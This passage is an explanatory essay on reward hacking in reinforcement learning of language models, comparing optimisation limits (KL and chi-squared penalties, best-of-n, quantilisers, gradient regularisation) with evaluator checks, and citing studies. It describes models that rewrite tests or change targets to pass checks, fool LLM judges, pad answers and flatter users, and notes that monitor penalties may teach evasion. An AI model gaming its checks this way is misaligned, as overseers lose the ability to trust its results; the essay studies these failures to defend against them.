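# Combining limits on optimisation with evaluator checks against reward hacking

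## What is reward hacking, and what are the two defences?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high reward by exploiting flaws in how its developers measure reward, without doing the task they intended. Other names for the problem include specification gaming and reward gaming. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trying things and receiving scores for them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the example of a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the course. They also give a human example, in which universities rejected their best applicants to look more selective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

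Developers have two main defences against reward hacking. They can limit how hard training pushes the system towards high reward, or they can have an evaluator check what the system produces. They can also do both, and whether that helps depends on where each acts in the training loop.

### Training on feedback

The model in training is the *policy*: for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. Developers usually freeze a copy of it before training begins. This copy is the *reference policy*, and it lets them measure how far the policy has drifted. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a loop of three steps:

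1. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts.
2. An evaluator gives each output a number, its reward.
3. An optimiser changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

For one output y to a prompt x, the update has the form

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability, and A is how much better the output scored than average. A positive A makes the output more likely next time, a negative A less likely. Training repeats the loop over thousands of batches or more.

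The update uses only the number A from the evaluator. It therefore reinforces an output that exploited a flaw in the scoring as strongly as one that earned the same score through good work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the policy doesn't need to understand the flaw. Favouring high scores is enough to make a rare exploit common.

### A coding example

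*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment that makes reward hacking easy to see. The model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It can edit both solution.py, which states the problem and has a blank for the answer, and test.py, which holds the code that checks the answer.

The reward in training is 1 if test.py reports a pass and 0 otherwise. This is the *proxy reward*, the measurable score that training maximises in place of what people want. The *true reward* is how well the output serves its intended purpose. Here, it is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7, and the target is 22.

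| What the model hands in | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 + 7, with the rest of both files untouched | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 + 7, with the rest of both files untouched | 0 | 0 |
| 3 + 5 + 7, with the target changed from 22 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 + 5 + 7, with the check rewritten to report a pass | 1 | 0 |

Khalifa and colleagues count an output as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, as in the last two rows. This definition is hard to apply cleanly on most tasks, because measuring the true reward on every output takes too much work. Countdown-Code is useful because arithmetic can determine the true reward exactly and with little compute.

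Models trained on a flawed proxy don't always learn to hack it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this reward, and only two learned to exploit it. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up hacking about 60% of the time, always by changing the target. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the models before this training, using worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack without the fine-tuning, then hacked 96% of the time, almost always by removing the check.

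### Reward models, verifiers and judges

The score in the loop can come from several kinds of evaluator. For tasks such as writing or advice, where no program can mark the answer, developers commonly use a *reward model*: a model that they train on human or AI preferences to score outputs. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the reward model's scores r into a predicted choice:

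P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an output's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

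A *verifier* is a program that tests an output against a fixed criterion, for example by running unit tests or checking the final answer to a maths problem. An *LLM judge* is a general language model that returns a verdict on one or more outputs, given written instructions on how to judge them.

Each of these leaves something out. Wang and colleagues describe reward models that learned to favour an authoritative tone or neat formatting because annotators tended to approve of them. A judge passes on its own biases. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its actual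 job.

### Overoptimisation

In that case the true measure stayed flat, but often it falls. *Overoptimisation* means further gains in proxy reward that leave the true reward flat or falling. Usually, proxy and true reward rise together early in training, because the policy is making real improvements that the evaluator recognises. Later the easy improvements run out, and the policy increasingly raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. The true reward peaks and then declines while the proxy keeps rising.

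Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, so testing it on new prompts won't reveal the overoptimisation if the same evaluator does the scoring.

The curve is common but not universal. Wahi notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every output the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting for it does no harm. Some proxies produce steady improvement, and others an immediate decline. The result depends on whether the proxy's errors fall on outputs that optimisation favours.

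Drawing such a curve requires the true reward at many points in training, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a *gold reward model*, a 6-billion-parameter reward model whose scores stood in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, recorded both scores, and found that the gold score rose and then fell.

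Researchers still use this method, at larger scale. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In some runs they drew the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the weaker output sometimes won, as happens with human annotators.

Using a gold reward model as a stand-in for the true reward has a weakness: the experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it misses any fault the two share, such as scoring long answers too highly. Results are more reliable when the true reward can be computed. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "gold reward" in its work with Countdown-Code, but computes it by running the model's solution against the original, unmodified test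 file.

### Measuring drift

To limit optimisation, developers need a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The standard measure is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. To estimate it, developers sample outputs from the policy, take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, and average the results.

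Take a coding prompt with only two possible outcomes. The reference policy solves the problem honestly 90% of the time and tampers with the tests 10% of the time. After some training the policy does each half the time. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

If training continues until the policy tampers 90% of the time, the figure rises to about 1.76. The figure also depends on how often the reference policy tampered. If the reference policy had tampered only 1% of the time, training to 50% would have given 1.61 instead of 0.51.

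If the labels are swapped, the reference policy solves the problem 10% of the time and fails 90% of the time. When training again brings this to half and half, the divergence is still 0.51. KL divergence depends only on the probabilities, so a real improvement increases it as much as a hack that changes the probabilities by the same amount.

### Limiting optimisation

An *optimisation limit* is any rule that restricts how far the policy, or the selection of its outputs, may move towards high proxy reward. According to Lambert, the KL penalty is the most popular as of 2026. It reduces the reward as the policy diverges from a reference model. Developers can also stop training early, or choose the best of only a few candidate outputs instead of thousands.

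Skalse and colleagues give a theoretical reason to limit optimisation. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order. For example, a robot's owner might value cleaning each of three rooms equally but reward the robot only for cleaning the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a policy may be any random mixture of behaviours, a proxy can avoid being hackable only when either it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless. This worst-case result shows that a badly ranked pair of policies exists, but training may never encounter it.

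*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why staying close to a starting point should help. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the real goal under familiar behaviour. For example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people drive them. The paper therefore requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which serves as the starting point. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Staying near the base policy keeps the optimised policy within the range of behaviour where the proxy was informative.

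### Checking outputs

An *evaluator check* is a judgement of an output by a reward model, verifier, judge, detector or person. Training can use such a check in four ways, and results for one use may not apply to another.

A check can be part of the reward. Damani and colleagues trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell the policy's outputs from demonstrations of the task, and multiplied the test result by the discriminator's probability that the output was a demonstration. A hacked solution that passes the tests gets almost no reward when the discriminator detects it. On Countdown-Code, policies whose only reward was the test result hacked more than 96% of the time, whether training used no KL penalty or either of two penalty weights. Damani and colleagues suggest that a hacked file can reuse so much ordinary code that its KL divergence stays low. With the discriminator and a small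 KL penalty, the rate of hacking was 1%. The result comes from one small model on one task, and 90% of the demonstrations were honest.

A check can also filter what enters the training data. Dropping flagged outputs from the update is called *screening*. Screened outputs have no direct effect on the policy, whereas a penalty makes flagged outputs less likely. A filter fails when it has the same flaw as the proxy. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked examples and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. The 1.2% that were hacks got into the data because they had passed the tests too.

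The third job is to supply labels. Lambert notes that many developers now use LLM judges to produce the preference data for training reward models. Here the check affects the policy indirectly, by changing the proxy used to train it.

Finally, developers can use a check to decide when to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a way to do this on platforms that run many training jobs at once. Training loss never rises in either healthy or hacking runs, so a rule that stopped jobs when the loss levelled off had a precision of only about 52%. A rule based on separate evaluation scores did at least 24 percentage points better, even when the scores were noisy. However, this rule needed frequent evaluations, and it saved less than 1% of training time when jobs were evaluated only at every 30% of their length.

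The same kind of model can serve as the flawed proxy or as the evaluator that checks for hacking. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the small reward model is the proxy, but another developer might use an identical model to catch outputs that fool a different scorer. Damani and colleagues used LLM judges in both roles when they trained a model to write stories. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite supplied the training reward, and GPT-5.5, with different instructions, did the main evaluation. If the policy's updates depend on an evaluator's judgements, that evaluator becomes part of the proxy, and training will reward outputs that fool it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* raises this concern about penalties for detected hacking, which could teach a model to evade the monitor. The paper introduces three environments for studying the problem, in which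 Qwen3-4B overwrites tests, flatters users in a medical chat, and hacks a biography-writing task.

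## How can optimisation be limited, and what does a limit guarantee alone?

Most optimisation limits use no information about which outputs the evaluator misjudges. Some still have proven bounds on how much harm they can allow or how much true reward they can preserve. Each proof depends on assumptions about the evaluator's errors or about the policy that training starts from.

### The KL penalty

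With a KL penalty, training aims to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the proxy reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's outputs, and the weight β sets the price of drift. For any β above zero, exactly one policy maximises this expression:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each output's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. Aouad and colleagues call this exponential tilting. They applied it directly to 8,192 sampled outputs per prompt, as an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Real training only approximates this ideal.

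In the earlier coding example, the reference policy tampers with the tests 10% of the time. If a flawed evaluator scores tampering one point higher than an honest solution, optimising with β = 1 multiplies the odds of tampering by e, about 2.7, which raises its probability from 10% to 23%. The probability is 45% with β = 0.5 and over 99.9% with β = 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β that works well with one reward model can therefore be far too low for another.

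### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference policy, without changing its parameters, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so n sets the strength of optimisation.

The drift this causes has a simple formula. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank. For the best of n draws to have rank u, one draw must land there and the other n − 1 must fall below it, which gives a probability density of n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, and if no outputs tie it comes to

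KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n also limits how likely any particular output can become, to at most n times its probability in one draw. This is because the system can return an output only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in one draw. The table applies this limit to a hack that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 outputs and that always gets the top score.

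| n | KL divergence | Upper bound on the hack's probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | none | 99.8% |

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), derived a guarantee about harm from this kind of cap, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the result. A *quantiliser* ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution might describe what a careful person would do.

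An output in the top fraction has its original probability D(y) divided by q, and every other output has probability zero. So no output becomes more than 1/q times likelier. Now let c(y) be the hidden cost of an output, meaning harm that the proxy fails to count, and suppose it is never negative. Then

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ Σ (D(y)/q) × c(y) = (1/q) × expected cost under D

Suppose one in 100,000 outputs from the trusted distribution does 1,000 units of damage, so the expected damage is 0.01 per output. With q = 0.1 the expected damage is at most 0.1, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 1. If the damaging output had the top score, a system that always picked the highest-scoring output would do 1,000 units of damage every time. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap on probabilities achieves a higher expected proxy reward.

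The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that best-of-n is a rough version of quantilisation. Best-of-100 and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 both make any output at most 100 times more likely than it is under the trusted distribution, so the bound on harm applies to both. The essay is sceptical about how much this helps. Making q smaller improves outputs only by selecting rarer ones from the trusted distribution, which weakens the guarantee at the same rate, and finding them takes about 1/q samples.

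Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantiliser's guarantee also requires a limit on how far the true reward can exceed the proxy. Without that limit, a quantiliser could discard outputs that score low on the proxy but have an enormously higher true reward. If the true reward can be any distance above or below the proxy, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

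Carey also tested quantilisers on three control tasks with flawed rewards, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In one task, a simulated robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and a standard reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilisers earned more true reward than standard agents on all three tasks. They clearly outperformed imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to a pinball game, which was one of the two tasks where imitation did better.

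A more basic problem is finding a reference distribution to trust. If the reference policy in the coding example tampers 10% of the time and tampering always scores highest, the top tenth of its outputs all involve tampering, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would tamper every time. The bound still holds, but it offers no protection here because it allows a tenfold increase, from 10% to 100%.

### Does a KL penalty improve the true reward?

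These bounds describe worst cases. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what usually happens, using their gold reward model. They optimised against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

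The constant a reflects the early gains, and b reflects how quickly exploitation of the proxy erodes them. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could drift further before the gold score fell. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they then tested it up to n = 60,000.

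Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, they varied the penalty's weight, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The weight didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A heavier penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty can limit how far a run diverges but can't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

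They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage of optimisation, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The reinforcement learning curve also seems to fit methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this fit using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

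How large should the KL budget be? Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking it to the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget K and M preference comparisons, they proved that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

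where p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further drift can't raise this ceiling and risks overoptimisation. The useful budget thus grows very slowly with data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles it, if p is close to 1.

Their experiments fitted the prediction well. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve had an R² of 0.992, but log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the data don't firmly establish the exact shape. The fit for √M was much worse.

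### When to stop training

If a penalty acts like early stopping, the problem is knowing when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric answer.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each situation. All possible policies form a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward is how far it lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle θ between them.

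Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. If θ is less than 90°, this also raises the true reward. Eventually the path hits a face and turns to follow it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction. After enough turning, the path can be more than 90° from the true reward, and from then on every step lowers it.

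The developers don't know the true reward's direction, but they may have an upper limit on θ. The rule is to stop when

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × (steepest possible rate of gain)

With θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its steepest rate. At exactly half, the path is 60° from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If the true reward's direction is 30° from the proxy's on the opposite side, it is at a right angle to the path, so the true reward could fall if the path turned any further from the proxy.

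Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule stops optimisation as soon as *any* true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one is still rising. This caution reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the developers' limit on θ is too low. Applying the rule to a language model would also mean estimating an enormous number of coordinates, so developers have reason to let a second evaluator choose the stopping point.

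### Why rare, extreme errors matter

A KL penalty can also fail if the evaluator's rarest mistakes are large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how quickly large errors become rare. The error has *light tails* if the probability that it exceeds a value t falls at least exponentially as t grows, as in a normal distribution, and *heavy tails* if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

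If the reference policy's proxy reward has heavy tails, a policy can provably reach any average proxy reward, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but very occasionally produces an output whose proxy reward has a huge error.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A policy can shift its behaviour so that this happens with probability 10/t instead, which adds at least 10 points to its average proxy reward. The KL divergence is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and only about 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000, although the gain is at least 10 points in both cases. With a light tail, where the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the same shift requires a KL divergence of about 10 at either value of t, because such large errors are much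 rarer to begin with.

The heavy-tailed strategy may not increase the true reward at all. If the true reward has light tails and the KL divergence approaches zero, the average true reward cannot rise above the reference policy's, however high the proxy reward goes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β can make the optimal policy's true reward arbitrarily high. Some of the optimisation still increases the error, but enough of it increases the true reward.

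The rewards from current reward models seem to be light-tailed, which is the safe case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found distributions mostly consistent with this. They also searched for token sequences to which the larger model gave unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but raise the average reward by only about 0.03 points. The search couldn't cover all possible sequences, so more extreme errors may exist.

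The independence assumption is the weaker part of the argument, and Kwa and colleagues accept that it probably fails in practice. A test that gives a reward of 0 or 1 has no tails, yet Damani and colleagues' policies hacked such a test almost every time despite a KL penalty. The test's errors occurred exactly where the true reward was zero, so they weren't independent of it. Light tails rule out very large errors, but a policy can still do badly by exploiting a modest error very often.

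### Chi-squared penalties

One response is to penalise outputs more heavily when the reference policy rarely produces them. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*, which is the ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the trained policy's outputs, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it rises much more slowly when the ratio is large.

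In the coding example, raising the tampering rate from 10% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.51 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.8. Starting from 1% instead gives 1.61 and 24, so the KL divergence is about three times as large and the chi-squared divergence about fourteen times as large. The two measures differ even more in the heavy-tailed example. As t goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, while the chi-squared divergence grows from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

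Chi-squared divergence also gives a lower bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and measure each reward's gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Suppose a policy gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence of 1. If the correlation r is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If r is 0.4, the bound falls just below zero and no longer guarantees improvement. The formula also shows how strong the penalty should be, since a weaker correlation calls for staying closer to the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same objective. Developers must estimate r, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

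In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with a language model, training with no penalty cut the gold score from 16.37 to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs, though the chi-squared results varied less. In simulated insulin control, the choice of what to compare mattered more than the choice of divergence. Penalties on the actions the policy chose at each moment left the true reward slightly below the base policy's, while penalties on the situations it reached, such as the patient's glucose levels, greatly improved it with either divergence.

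### Gradient regularisation and reference resets

All the limits so far restrict distance from a starting point, which also restricts how much the policy can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer training towards regions where the proxy is accurate, however far away they are. Training maximises

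J − γ × ‖∇J‖²

where J is the policy's average proxy reward and ∇J its gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises J fastest. The second term penalises steepness, with weight γ. Optimisation then favours flat peaks, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward, over sharp ones.

The argument that a gradient penalty reduces reward hacking has three steps. First, penalising the gradient leads training to flat peaks. Second, at a flat peak, similar outputs tend to receive similar proxy rewards. Third, if similar outputs deserve similar rewards, a large jump in proxy reward between two of them must be an evaluator error. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a high mark because of stray brackets.

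The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed variation, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also assumes that both rewards change smoothly between similar outputs. This is doubtful for reasoning tasks, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The proof covers only sharp mistakes by the evaluator. If the evaluator consistently overrates a broad class of outputs, such as long answers, its reward has a flat peak in the wrong place, and the method could lead training towards it. Ackermann and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't observe it.

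They also offer a new explanation for *reference resets*, an existing technique that replaces the reference policy with the current one at intervals, so the policy can drift indefinitely over successive rounds. In theory, several rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with a proportionally smaller β, but on a summarisation task no fixed β matched the gold scores that resets achieved. During each round the gradient grew and then shrank, and as it shrank the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. This suggests that the result depends on the path training takes as well as on the objective.

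The table compares the methods on Qwen 2.5 models. The first three rows give win rates against reference answers on general instructions, with a trained reward model as the proxy. The other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the instruction experiments, Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method's strength separately for each model size.

| Task and model size | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
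|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Maths with LLM judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Maths with LLM judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |
| Maths with rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |

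With the LLM judge and no limit, the 1.5B model learned to fool the judge and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. A KL penalty prevented the collapse, and gradient regularisation led to higher final accuracy. With the rule-based check, which was harder to fool, the KL penalty hurt the smaller model more than it helped.

To see how the reward model's quality affects the comparison, the researchers repeated the whole 1.5B instruction experiment with three different starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularisation did significantly better than both a KL penalty and resets with the weaker reward models, but resets were slightly ahead with the strongest one. Three reward models are too few to show how good a reward model must be for resets to do better. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied both the preference data and the final verdicts, so these win rates would not reveal any fault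 in its preferences.

### Distance and direction

A limit on distance restricts drift equally whether the evaluator judges the resulting outputs accurately or badly. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted outputs from training runs by whether the reward model's training data made every token plausible in its position. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the outputs met this condition, but on only 58.1%, not far above chance, when they didn't. A KL penalty doesn't account for this difference, so it can block useful exploration where the reward model is reliable and still allow drift where it isn't.

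An evaluator can misjudge even familiar outputs, and a limit on optimisation can't remove those errors. Suppose a reference policy fails a coding test 90% of the time, passes honestly 9% of the time and passes by tampering 1% of the time. Every pass earns a reward of 1. The KL optimum preserves the relative odds of outputs with equal rewards, so honest passes stay nine times as common as tampering for any β. As β approaches zero, the policy's pass rate approaches 100%, with 90% of passes honest and 10% achieved by tampering.

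If the reference policy instead tampers 9% of the time and passes honestly 1% of the time, the same training at the same KL divergence produces a policy that tampers 90% of the time. Regularisation alone can't distinguish correct outputs from errors that the evaluator accepts.

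## What can an evaluator check achieve alone?

An evaluator check can provide information about which high-scoring outputs are wrong, which a limit on drift can't. Developers could therefore leave optimisation running and improve the evaluator instead, and this does reduce reward hacking, sometimes by a lot. But an evaluator's accuracy before training doesn't reliably predict its accuracy during training, and even an accurate evaluator can't enforce a requirement missing from its instructions.

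### Accuracy before and during training

A check's *true positive rate* is the share of bad outputs it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of good outputs it wrongly flags. Developers usually measure both on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes which outputs the check receives.

Suppose that on a hard coding problem, 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs are correct and accepted by the verifier, 1% are wrong but accepted, and the rest are wrong and rejected. The verifier then judges 99% of outputs correctly. If training raises the probability of every accepted output by the same factor until the policy always passes, 91% of its outputs will be wrong, and the same verifier's accuracy on this problem will have fallen from 99% to 9%.

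Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a more accurate verifier can lead to worse training results. They began with rule-based verifiers for maths, which rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because the format was unfamiliar. To recover these answers, they used a small language model to recheck the rejected ones. Adding an off-the-shelf model of 1.5 billion parameters raised the trained policy's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned the same model to verify answers. On a fixed set of answers, 73% of those it accepted were correct, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%. Yet the policy trained with this more accurate verifier peaked at only 55.6.

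Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned verifiers were more vulnerable to hacking. Empty characters or garbled text easily fooled every verifier that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were more robust, and a training run with one of them showed no hacking.

A check can also weaken as the policy becomes more capable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a verifier that judged answers without a reference solution. The verifier's true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers became stronger.

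### Which errors does training exploit?

The kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. A language model had to cite the features of a request that determined whether an access-control program allowed or blocked it. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could work out which features mattered in each case. Training on the true reward raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

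They also trained against flawed verifiers. One checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667.

A cruder verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. It was no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad ones, but it did less damage, leaving the true reward at 0.714. Nearly every output got full marks from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave the policy nothing to learn from. An LLM judge that mostly ranked explanations correctly did no harm.

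Measurements before training can therefore be useful if they cover more than accuracy. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the type of failure from how often a verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, whether it scored too generously or too harshly, and how often outputs hit the maximum reward in a short pilot run. They could not predict how much damage would occur, which varied between replications.

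A policy seems to find an evaluator's error sooner when the error rewards a feature that is already common in good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to an LLM judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words. Six of eight combinations of bias and task led to hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. It generally began sooner when the favoured feature was more common in successful outputs early in training. This is probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good work, though six cases can't establish this.

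### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a better verifier helps on open-ended questions. In this kind of training, each prompt comes with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. An LLM judge acts as the verifier and marks each criterion as met or not met. In these datasets all the weights were positive, so

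reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They ran each experiment once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every run had the same small KL penalty (β = 0.01), so the results show the effect of changing the verifier but not what would happen without a limit on optimisation.

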